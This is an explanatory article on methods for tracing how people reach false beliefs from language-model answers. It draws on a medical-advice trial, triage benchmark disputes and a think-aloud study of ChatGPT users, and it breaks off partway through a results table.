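# Finding where people are misled by language models: think-aloud, eye tracking and cognitive task analysis

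## What tests of a model alone leave out, and how a person's reasoning is traced

Process tracing methods record the steps by which a person reaches a judgement, as well as the judgement itself. Psychologists developed most of these methods long before language models existed, to study how people solve puzzles, read text or command a fire crew. Researchers now apply them to people who use chatbots and AI search, because a model can give a correct answer and still leave its user believing something untrue.

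In an invented case, Daniel is driving to his sister's on Sunday and asks a language model about parking on her road, Mill Street. The model replies that parking charges there apply from Monday to Saturday, and that there is no charge on Sundays. Both statements are true, but Daniel wrongly concludes from them that he can leave his car there. It is the first Sunday of the month, when a market fills the street and the council tows any car in the way.

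In a second version of the case, the model wrongly tells Daniel that charges apply every day of the week. He remembers paying nothing on an earlier Sunday, so he opens the council's page, finds the real charges and the market notice, and parks somewhere else. His belief ends up correct even though the output was wrong. A fact-checker who saw only the two replies would pass the first, which led to him losing his car, and fail the second, which did no harm.

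Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Daniel would have overrelied if he had accepted the false reply, but he did not overrely on the true one, because it contained no wrong statement. A study that counts only overreliance will therefore miss people who draw a wrong conclusion from correct text.

*RCMN* (2026), a dataset and benchmark drawn from influential public discourse, classifies messages by how they mislead a reader, rather than only by whether each claim is true. Its categories include miscontextualisation and unsupported inference. Language models are poor at assigning messages to these categories. On unsupported inference, the best of five models, Claude Fable 5, reached an F1 score of 0.578, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Checking the text with a second model is a weak substitute for finding out what readers concluded.

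Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, go further and treat error as something the model and reader produce together. They had people rate answers from anonymised models over three rounds. The raters often conflated separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance, and relied more on surface features as the tasks grew denser, so wrong but well-formed answers passed as credible. This account fairly describes how such errors survive, but to find where a belief went wrong, it helps to treat the model's output and the reader's belief separately.

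### From a question to an action

Seven steps lie between Daniel's question and his parked car, and things could go wrong at any of them.

| Step | How it could go wrong on Mill Street |
|---|---|
| The user describes the problem | Daniel asks about "Sunday" and leaves out the date |
| The model answers | The reply covers charges and omits the market |
| The user reads | The reply does mention the market, in a last line that Daniel skips |
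| The user interprets | Daniel takes "no charge" to mean "parking allowed" |
| The user checks, or does not | Daniel never opens the council's page |
| The user forms a belief | Daniel sees the market notice and trusts the model over it |
| The user acts | Daniel knows about the market, is late, and parks there anyway |

When Daniel asks a follow-up question, he returns to the top of the table. His car is towed in every row, but the remedies differ. If he left out the date, the model could have asked for it, and if he skipped the last line, a better layout might have prevented the tow. In the last row he held no false belief, but someone who studied only where he parked would wrongly conclude that he did.

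A model-only benchmark scores a model's output with no human user involved, so it leaves out everything that happens after the model answers. It usually also leaves out the user's own description of the problem, because the test's designers have written the question out in full. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argues that outcomes for people depend on the user, the context and the course of the interaction, and that the single-turn format of most benchmarks hides behaviour that builds up over a longer exchange. The product around the model also matters. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compares responses on a subset of prompts from two benchmarks and calls for evaluations that account for the interfaces people use to reach these systems. Asking people to vote on answers does not fix these omissions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered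 Large Language Models* (2026) criticises voting sites such as Chatbot Arena as brittle or out of line with how people use AI, and recommends tests in natural, multi-step settings.

Some benchmarks include a simulated person. In *InteractiveWorld* (2026), one model assists another model that plays the human, and the score is how often this "human" completes the task. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best assistant, with a success rate of 41.7%. An ideal assistant paired with the same simulated human reached 100%, so the shortfall came from the assistance. Most failures began when models misread a scene or lost track of changes in it. Such a benchmark covers more of the sequence than a question-and-answer test does, but it cannot show what a real person would have skipped, misread or believed.

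Scoring real users' final answers shows how often people end up wrong after the whole sequence, and a comparison group without the model shows whether the model helped. An Oxford trial of medical advice did this and found a gap between what models could identify alone and what their users could. But a wrong final answer could come from any row of the table, and finding out which one requires a record of what happened before that answer.

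### Methods for recording the steps

Thinking aloud is the most direct method. Participants are recorded saying their thoughts as they occur, without explaining them. Daniel might mutter "no charge Sunday, good, I'll leave it outside hers", and the recording would capture his jump from "free" to "allowed". The method can reveal interpretation, checking and belief. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) sets out the standard theory, which proposes that people can report what they are currently attending to, a handful of items in short-term memory. Saying something already in words takes almost no extra effort. Describing a mental picture takes some translation, which may slow the task a little but, according to the theory, should not change its course. Asking for reasons can change it, because the person has to attend to things they would otherwise have left alone. The method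 also misses some thoughts. Recognising a familiar word or face can take 50 to 100 milliseconds and leaves only its result in memory, and people tend to fall silent when a task gets hard, which may be just when a researcher most wants to hear them.

A retrospective report is an account of one's thinking given after the task. The participant works undisturbed, and the report can in principle cover any step they noticed. Immediately after a short task, some of the thoughts are still in short-term memory; later the participant must retrieve them, and may retrieve the wrong ones. Some researchers prompt recall with a replay. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) showed people a replay of their own eye movements over a problem they had just solved. The wording of the question also matters. If an interviewer asks Daniel "Did you consider whether parking was allowed?",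 he can say yes without remembering anything. It is much stronger evidence if he mentions parking himself when asked what he was thinking. Ericsson and Simon make this argument using a puzzle-solver's subgoals, and rank an unprompted mention above the answer to a leading question even though both convey the same fact.

Eye tracking records where a person looks while reading, using a camera or similar device. The eyes move in jumps called saccades and pause between them in fixations, when people take in almost all new visual information. In silent reading, fixations average 225 to 250 milliseconds and a typical saccade covers seven to nine letters, according to Rayner (2009), in *Eye movements and attention in reading, scene perception, and visual search*. A skilled reader's eyes jump backwards about 10 to 15% of the time. These jumps are called regressions, and longer ones become more common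 when the reader is having trouble understanding the text. To study how people read a model's reply, researchers mark areas of interest on the screen, such as a sentence or a source link, and calculate measures for each, including total reading time and go-past time. Go-past time runs from when the eyes first enter an area until they move beyond it, so it includes any return to earlier text.

Gaze is an imperfect guide to what a person has read and understood. Skilled readers fixate about 85% of content words but only about 35% of function words such as "the" and "of", and they probably process many of the skipped words during the previous fixation. If Daniel did not fixate the word "no", he may still have read it, and a long fixation on "charge" would not show what he took it to mean. Fixations also lengthen to between 275 and 325 milliseconds when people read aloud, so a researcher who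 records speech and gaze together may be measuring a slower kind of reading.

An interaction log is a timed record of clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. It preserves the user's exact description of the problem and can show whether they opened another source before they acted. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a typical laboratory arrangement, with the task on the left half of the screen and both the model and a search engine on the right, so that the log captures checking. Participants don't have to say anything, but thirty seconds without a click could mean that they were reading carefully or doing something unrelated.

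Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues, goals and judgements behind a person's decisions. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, present it as a way to study experts in complex and uncertain work. One of its most widely used forms is the critical decision method. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed it in 1988, working with fire ground commanders for the U.S. Army Research Institute. The interview goes over one real incident in four passes, or sweeps:

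1. The expert picks an incident in which they made the decision, and tells it from start to finish.
2. The interviewer tells the story back, the expert corrects it, and together they draw up a timeline of the turning points.
3. At each turning point the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what they expected, what they were trying to achieve and which other options they weighed.
4. The interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as what a novice would have done.

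This method suits decisions that no researcher was there to record. It covers both how the person first understood the problem and what they then did, but it is slow. Brown and colleagues cite a study of emergency responders that needed more than 51 hours of interviews for 31 people. Two features need care when the decision was a mistake. Interviewers in this tradition are not supposed to judge whether the expert chose well, so somebody has to establish separately what was true. Ericsson and Simon also class answers to hypothetical questions as products of inference, so answers from the fourth sweep are better evidence of what the expert thinks now than of what they thought at the time.

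### When the record is wrong

Reactivity is a change in thinking or behaviour caused by the act of measuring it. Suppose a researcher asks Daniel why he thinks he can park on Mill Street. He realises that he does not know, opens the council's page and finds out about the market. The study then records him as a careful user, although he checked only because of the researcher's question. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that asking people to explain their thinking can cause reactivity, but that plain thinking aloud does not. Russo and colleagues, however, found that plain thinking aloud changed accuracy on two of their four laboratory tasks.

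Validity is how far a record shows the thinking it is taken to show. A report may be inaccurate, which Russo and colleagues call an error of commission. For example, Daniel says afterwards that he checked the street sign, because he normally checks signs, but this time he walked straight past it. A report may also be incomplete, which is an error of omission. Daniel hesitated over the word "charge" but never mentions it. Ericsson and Simon recount a real example from 1931, in which Norman Maier gave people a hint while they worked on a problem involving a pendulum. Those who described the solution as arriving in a single step reported no memory of the hint, while those who described several steps all mentioned it.

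In Ericsson and Simon's model, a report is incomplete because the person never attended to the information, attended to it but did not say it, or has since forgotten it. Russo and colleagues consider invented thoughts usually more serious than omissions, because they enter the analysis as though they were real. But omissions may be just as damaging when the aim is to find where a reader was misled, because the reader quite likely never noticed the step that misled them.

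As Russo and colleagues point out, there is no perfect record of thought to check a think-aloud report against. Testing the report's accuracy is nearly impossible without a second record made at the same time. Daniel's claim to have read the whole reply is more credible if an eye tracker shows that his gaze reached the last line. If the tracker shows that he never scrolled that far, his claim is false, even if he believes it.

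### Why researchers plant errors

A researcher has to know about the market to score Daniel's belief as false, but many questions people bring to a language model have no known correct answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how older studies of reliance could compare a system's recommendation of A or B with a correct label. But a language model may argue for both options or decline to recommend either, so the user has no clear recommendation to accept or reject. The paper proposes measuring outcomes instead, including whether users achieved their goals, and notes that it may take days or weeks to see whether advice or a plan worked. A laboratory session of about an hour is too short to measure such delayed outcomes.

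One way around this is to set questions with known answers and let the model make its own mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used this approach in a think-aloud study of people questioning ChatGPT. The errors are natural, but the researcher cannot choose where they occur, and a stronger model may make too few errors to study on questions that are easy to check.

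Researchers can instead plant an error by putting a false statement into a model's output, then score how far people adopt it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance*, the experimenters inserted plausible misinformation into the replies in each of three tasks, to imitate invented facts, outdated knowledge and prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads). They then scored how far each participant's final submission repeated the misinformation or showed its influence. Researchers can also use a planted error with other instruments, by drawing an eye-tracking area of interest around the false sentence or checking the log for a search made after it appeared.

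Planting false statements tests whether people accept them, so it is of little use in cases like Daniel's first, where every statement was true. A participant may also copy a false sentence into their submission without believing it, perhaps because time was short. Asking participants during the task what they believe or how confident they are, known as a belief probe, can distinguish copying from believing, but the question may itself prompt them to check the sentence.

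## The medical advice trial: correct knowledge lost in conversation

Medical cases let researchers score people's conclusions without planting errors, because doctors can agree on the right answers before anyone takes part. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* traces this kind of test to a 2015 study of symptom checkers, websites and apps that suggest diagnoses from the symptoms people enter. Two doctors settled the answers to 45 short written cases, called vignettes, and a researcher then typed every case into the symptom checkers. Most later studies copied this procedure, which tests the software without its intended users. In February 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) reported a trial in which members of the public did the typing.

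The team recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read one or two scenarios written as though they were happening to them. For each scenario, the team asked which healthcare service they needed, and then why, including every medical condition they considered relevant. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The team collected 600 responses per group.

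Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance.

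Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might point to, and the researchers merged their lists. They counted a participant's answer as correct if it named any condition on the merged list, even if its other guesses were wrong. The matching software tolerated misspellings. On a sample of 200 answers that the researchers also scored by hand, it made two false matches and missed two correct answers. Strict scoring therefore cannot explain the low results.

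### Two drops

The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions with no participant involved. They then searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions the model had mentioned. This gives three measurements for each model.

| Model | Names a relevant condition alone | Mentions one in conversation | User's final answer includes one | First drop | Second drop |
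|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% | 29.0 points | over 31.2 points |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% | 32.2 points | over 32.5 points |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% | 17.6 points | over 38.7 points |

Llama 3 did best when the models were tested alone and Command R+ did worst, but Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversations with real people. The conversation figures have margins of error of about six points either way, so this reversal may be due to chance. Even so, the models' ranking when tested alone did not usefully predict which would do best with users.

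Both drops are net differences between percentages, so they do not show how much of the first came from users describing their symptoms badly or how much of the second came from users ignoring good advice. The first drop also includes a change in the question. Models working alone were told to name conditions, whereas a user might ask only whether to see a doctor and get a sensible reply with no diagnosis in it. Some of the 29 points probably come from that difference, and some from models that misread an adequate description.

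The second drop understates how many users left out a correct suggestion. Some users must have named a relevant condition from their own knowledge, without the model mentioning it. Call their share of all GPT-4o responses *b*. The users who repeated a correct suggestion then made up less than 34.5 − *b* per cent, so more than 65.7 − (34.5 − *b*), or 31.2 + *b*, per cent received one and left it out. If *b* were 5, that would be more than 36 per cent. However, the search counted any condition named in the model's replies, even one the model called unlikely. A user who left out meningitis because the model had called it unlikely would therefore have been counted as omitting a correct suggestion, despite following the advice.

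The control group, who used a search engine or their own knowledge, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that the model users had. If just under 34.5% of the model users named one, then about 48% of the control group did, so around half of the control group also named nothing relevant.

Alone, GPT-4o chose the correct course of action in 64.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 48.8% and Command R+ in 55.5%. Users of each model chose correctly in less than 44.2% of cases, and the trial found no significant difference between them and the control group. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The researchers did not score the courses of action that the models recommended during conversations, so nobody can tell where these answers went wrong.

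Summaries of the trial often blur its two results. On their project page, Bean and colleagues write that "people are better off using online searches or their own judgment", which is true for naming conditions but not for deciding what to do. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley (2026) makes the opposite error in *Medical chatbots*, writing that the chatbots were no worse than unaided lay people. Participants who used chatbots were worse than the control group at naming conditions, and most of the control group used a search engine.

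### What the transcripts show

To see what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine never did. One of the 16, who had the gallstones scenario, did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

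The similarity between nine out of 30 transcripts (30%) and GPT-4o's 29-point drop is probably a coincidence. The transcripts cover all three models, and a sample that small is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply recommended calling part of a US phone number and also the Australian emergency line, though the participants were in the UK. Some users coped well with such errors. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms in a kidney stone scenario, one user corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

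Two conversations about the headache scenario show how hard it can be to tell whether the user or the model made the mistake. Both users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care, which was correct because the scenario describes bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present the pair as an extreme case of a model responding inconsistently to similar messages. But only the second user said the headache had come on suddenly, and Lumley points out that sudden onset is one of the two warning signs in the case. On that reading, the first user left out the crucial fact.

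Both readings are fair, but neither excuses the model's answer. The first user had mentioned a stiff neck, the other warning sign, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began. Lumley notes that doctors learn what to ask people without medical training, and expects that models could learn it too. History-taking matters a great deal. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the diagnosis that doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one eventually accepted in 66 cases. Most tests of models leave out the work of turning a person's complaint into a well-described case, which the paper calls the "preformulation gap".

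The transcripts are less informative about the second drop. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct. Someone picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were hardly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad.

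A transcript cannot show why a user left out part of a model's answer. Suppose a model replies that a headache could be a migraine, a tension headache or meningitis, and the user writes down "migraine". She may have skimmed past "meningitis", thought it far-fetched, or not known what it is. The transcript would be identical in all three cases. Recording users as they think aloud is one way to tell these cases apart.

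*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gives some support to the idea that people read the suggestions but cannot judge them. Ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in the style of patients. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between models, while the laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. But the lay raters were few, with a mean age of about 25, and they judged whole answers rather than choosing between medical conditions within one.

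Users' written reasons for their choices added a little to the transcripts. Two users seemed to have treated the model as a person, and one of them wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another had apparently withheld a symptom to test whether the model's suggestions would fit it. If that user had stopped after the first reply, the transcript would have shown only an incomplete description, and a researcher would have assumed the user had forgotten the symptom.

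People can even disagree about what the model was doing. The trial's 1,800 conversations with models are public. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters assessed twelve of the longer ones using a checklist designed for doctors' conversations with patients. When a model had not responded, one rater interpreted the silence as a technical fault and the other as hostility. A technical fault is more plausible. Bean and colleagues had to replace 98 participants because GPT-4o and Llama 3 had failed to respond before timing out, and a few briefer failures may have stayed in the data.

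Saving the chats did not interrupt anyone, so reactivity is less of a worry than with methods that make people talk. But participants could see both questions throughout the task. Some probably asked the model for a diagnosis because they knew they would have to name conditions, when at home they would only have asked what to do.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

After preregistering the trial, the team added experiments without human participants to see whether cheaper tests would have predicted its results. For one of these, they selected 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They then compared each model's score with its users' scores in the trial. The model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions in all 30 pairings of model and scenario, and higher than their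 score for choosing a course of action in 26 of the 30.

A gap of this kind is no surprise, but its size varied, so developers could not simply allow for it. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' scores, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Some conditions had few questions (six for tinnitus and ten for bleeding around the brain), which makes those exam scores unreliable and may make the correlation look weaker than it is. But small samples are unlikely to account for gaps of 60 points.

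In the other experiment, GPT-4o played the patient instead of a human participant. It did so in 300 conversations, ten for each pairing, with instructions to use simple language and not to invent symptoms. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 pairings, all ten chose the right course of action or none did.

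Simulated patients could still be useful if they did badly on the same scenarios as real people. To check this, the researchers fitted a line predicting human scores from simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real users also scored ten points higher. For choosing a course of action, the slopes were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+, all with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation had no predictive value. A likely reason is that one model with one set of instructions behaves like the same patient every time, while real people differ in what they forget to mention, such as where the pain is.

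Bean and colleagues tried only one simulator, and a better one might do better. Researchers continue to use simulated users. *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for evaluating triage chatbots, relies on them. *Ask or Answer* (2026), which tests ways of responding to health misinformation over several turns, has GPT-4o-mini play the users, citing the cost and difficulty of recruiting real participants. Human annotators checked whether the simulated users stayed true to their assigned levels of health literacy and belief, but a simulator could pass that check and still fail to predict what real people would do.

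### The dispute over exam-style triage tests

A test's format can also change its result when no user is involved. Early in 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, on triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that in more than half of emergencies, the product recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Its advice in borderline cases also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms.

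In this exam-like test, the product had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department now), using only the information in the message. It could not ask questions and had to state its confidence as a number. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the result came from these rules.

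In their first study, published in March 2026, they gave five models the same description of an asthma attack 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times out of 25 when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Across 17 scenarios, accuracy was 6.4 points higher when the models received patient-style messages without the exam rules. The paper's original title attributed the errors to the format and "not model capability".

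The team later added a second study, which undercut that claim. They tested six models on 60 of the original test's cases, varying the wording and the answer format separately. A doctor checked the versions rewritten in a patient's voice. The table's last column covers only the four cases for which D was the single correct answer.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
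|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with exam rules | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, exam rules removed | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free-text answers now scored worse than letter answers, the opposite of the asthma result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say their earlier framing does not hold in general, and they have changed the title. They attribute much of the reversal to scoring. Two language models converted each free-text answer into a letter, and they gave a C, for care within 24 to 48 hours, to every emergency they rated too low. Those answers typically told the patient to be seen that day. Around 60% of all free-text answers also gave conditional advice that a single letter can't express, such as to go to the emergency department if blood sugar was above a certain level.

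The original figure of 51.6% was also less reliable than it looked. It came from 64 responses to variants of just four cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The doctor who audited the answers did not agree that D was the right label for asthma. The replication also has weaknesses, because it relied on one doctor for these checks and tested the underlying models through a programming interface rather than testing ChatGPT Health itself. Its authors accept that a model may really give different advice when it has to choose a letter, so they cannot attribute the whole difference to scoring.

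Neither side tested how patients would interpret the answers. "Get seen today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" may be sound advice, and the auditing doctor rated most of the sampled answers as safe. But a person at home still has to know what ketones are, find a way to measure them and go to the emergency department if they are high. That is harder than carrying over a single word from the conversation, which Bean and colleagues' participants often failed to do.

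The dispute is also relevant to the first column of Bean and colleagues' results. They asked the models about conditions and courses of action in separate prompts, because models given both questions at once were less likely to stick to the multiple-choice format. Figures such as 94.7% therefore measure how well a model does when it is given one complete text and asked in one particular way. A different prompt might have made the first drop larger or smaller.

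### Newer models and real patients

The most obvious objection to the trial is that its models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. Better models could shrink the first drop, for instance by asking when a headache started. Medical knowledge alone seems less likely to shrink the second drop, because the model had already mentioned a relevant condition in those conversations.

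*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (October 2026) suggests that a chatbot designed to ask questions does get more information from people. The trial was offered to 5,960 adult users of the Google Health App in the US. It compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that guides people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better matched to the patient's situation. Participants who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask.

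Whether people feel prepared is a poor measure of whether they are right. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had named fewer relevant conditions. The Google study's outcomes do not show whether anyone left the conversation with a false belief about their health.

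Two other trials come closer to repeating the Oxford design. One, described in a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), was planned for 6,360 people in mainland China and compared a search engine with the DeepSeek models v3 and r1 on 48 vignettes. Participants gave a diagnosis and a level of urgency before and after using their assigned tool. That would separate people who already knew the answer from those who got it from the model, which the Oxford trial could not do. The trial finished in July 2025, but the entry gives no results. In Pakistan, Lahore University of Management Sciences is recruiting for a trial comparing a structured interface with a standard one. According to Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, the trial responds to earlier findings of "incomplete symptom sharing and poor interpretation of AI advice", which correspond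 roughly to the two drops.

The other main objection is that participants were acting. They had no pain and nothing at stake beyond a payment of £2.25. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the trial left out urgency and stress. This could bias the results in either direction. People who are ill can say where it hurts and have more reason to read the reply carefully. But they have no written summary of their symptoms to work from, and fear may make them describe those symptoms worse than an actor would. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, conclude that studies using vignettes are insufficient, and want researchers to recruit people in advance and have them document symptoms as they arise. Basu (2026), commenting on a trial of a chatbot that helps refer patients to specialists, writes that evidence from live clinical care "remains scarce".

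Studying real illness brings a different problem, because the record depends on what patients choose to write down. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed people in China for four weeks as they used models such as DeepSeek and Kimi while seeking care for conditions including migraine and thyroid cancer. Of the 42 people it recruited, seven dropped out, and the researchers excluded ten more because their diary entries were too brief or had too little to do with their health, leaving 25. People who write little in a diary may well also leave out symptoms when they describe a problem to a model, so a study like this could lose the users it most needs to observe.

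## Thinking aloud while questioning ChatGPT, and the experiment that followed

The medical trial's transcripts could not show why a user ignored part of a reply. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and four colleagues from Princeton University and Microsoft Research asked people to think aloud while questioning ChatGPT. The researchers then ran a much larger experiment to test the reasons participants had given for believing or doubting ChatGPT.

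Sixteen people took part in the think-aloud study by video call in June 2024. Each used ChatGPT to answer three questions, one on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one in mathematics. The questions included whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado and whether people can get Lyme disease from mosquitoes. No participant knew the answers beforehand. They could send as many messages as they liked and open any source that ChatGPT gave them, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves. At the end of each task, they gave a final answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7.

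The researchers had written the questions, so participants could not leave out a crucial detail the way users in the medical trial did when describing their symptoms. Any false belief therefore had to come from ChatGPT's reply or from what the participant did with it.

### Nine wrong answers out of thirteen

The participants made 48 attempts in total. ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 attempts, and participants finished with the right answer in 33 of those. The first reply did not answer the question in one attempt and was wrong in the other 13. Participants kept the wrong answer in nine of those 13.

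Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they were right. It averaged 6.15 when they kept a wrong answer and 5.97 when they accepted a right one.

Users in the medical trial often left a chatbot's correct suggestion out of their final answer, but that happened only once here. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A reply to a yes-or-no question usually contains one answer, whereas the medical chatbots mentioned more than two conditions per conversation and users had to choose among them.

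Nine out of 13 is 69%, but with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 87%. Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes that the 13 attempts were independent. They all came from the same group of 16 people, and the researchers drew the questions from a pool of only 12. If ChatGPT was especially bad at one question, several of the 13 may be the same mistake seen by different people. Kim and colleagues gave the figures only as context and used the study to look for possible causes.

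### From the wrong board to the right answer

One of the mathematics questions was a variant of an old chessboard puzzle. Sue puts one grain of rice on the first square of a Go board, then doubles the number on each new square, and the participant has to say how many grains go on the last. On a board with *n* squares, the answer is 2 to the power (*n* − 1), so somebody who gets the size of the board wrong can be far off even if the rest of their arithmetic is correct.

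A participant known as P2, who used language models every day but had no technical knowledge of them, went through four steps:

1. ChatGPT assumed the wrong size for the board and calculated an answer from it.
2. P2 judged the answer to be correct.
3. P2 checked sources and realised that ChatGPT had made a mistake.
4. P2 submitted the right answer.

A score based only on the final answer would not distinguish P2 from someone who had known the size of a Go board all along. The think-aloud record shows that P2 held a false belief for part of the session and that the sources corrected it. A click log would have shown P2 opening the sources, but not that P2 had believed the false answer until then.

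The record is less informative about why P2 accepted the answer in the first place. If P2 never wondered how big the board was, P2 had no thought about it to report.

### What participants said swayed them

In the recordings, Kim and colleagues found three features of ChatGPT's replies that participants mentioned when deciding whether to believe it: explanations, inconsistencies and sources.

The researchers use "explanation" to mean the supporting detail that ChatGPT adds to an answer, whether or not it reflects how the model produced that answer. One participant called explanations "very important for having reliability on the answer". Nine of the 16 participants took ChatGPT's replies as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers, which is probably a false belief. But the researchers had asked about this directly, so the participants' responses are weaker evidence.

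Inconsistencies made people suspicious. One participant read in ChatGPT's answers that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that both cities had hosted them twice. (Paris's third Games were still a month away.) Another participant, P8, had to find out whether Tesla's first car came before or after Dropbox. ChatGPT gave the car's date as 2008 and later as 2006. Dropbox dates from 2007, so the two years lead to opposite answers. P8 noticed the change, checked individual facts with ChatGPT over three more rounds, and got the answer right.

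Sources also seemed to help, but ChatGPT rarely offered them unless asked and provided them in only 17 of the 48 attempts. Participants then repeated their tasks with a list of suggested follow-up prompts, some of which asked for sources. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. In four other cases they checked sources and still agreed with ChatGPT's wrong answer. We can't conclude that the sources caused the corrections, because people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check them.

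The follow-up prompts, such as "Explain step by step" and "I think you are wrong. Try again," did little to improve accuracy. In 44 of 47 repeated attempts, participants gave the same answer as before. The other three changed from wrong to right, but in two of these ChatGPT had simply given the right answer the second time. Participants' confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in eight. One reason they gave for feeling surer was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. This is poor evidence, because a model can easily repeat a mistake.

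### Testing the reasons on 308 people

People can be wrong about what persuaded them. A participant who credits the explanation might have accepted the bare answer just as readily, and finding out requires showing people similar answers with and without one. Experiments can show what people do without showing what they were thinking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Researchers often see that people relied less on wrong answers and infer that they became more suspicious. Thinking aloud can suggest why people relied less, and an experiment can then test whether the suggested cause changes what they do.

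In August 2024, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 US adults online for such an experiment. Participants answered eight questions, each with a prepared reply from "Theta", an invented AI system. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations, each on a different question. Participants could open the links but could not search the web or continue the conversation. To write the explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. The wrong answers were therefore planted, unlike those in the think-aloud study.

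The table gives the percentage of replies with which participants agreed.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
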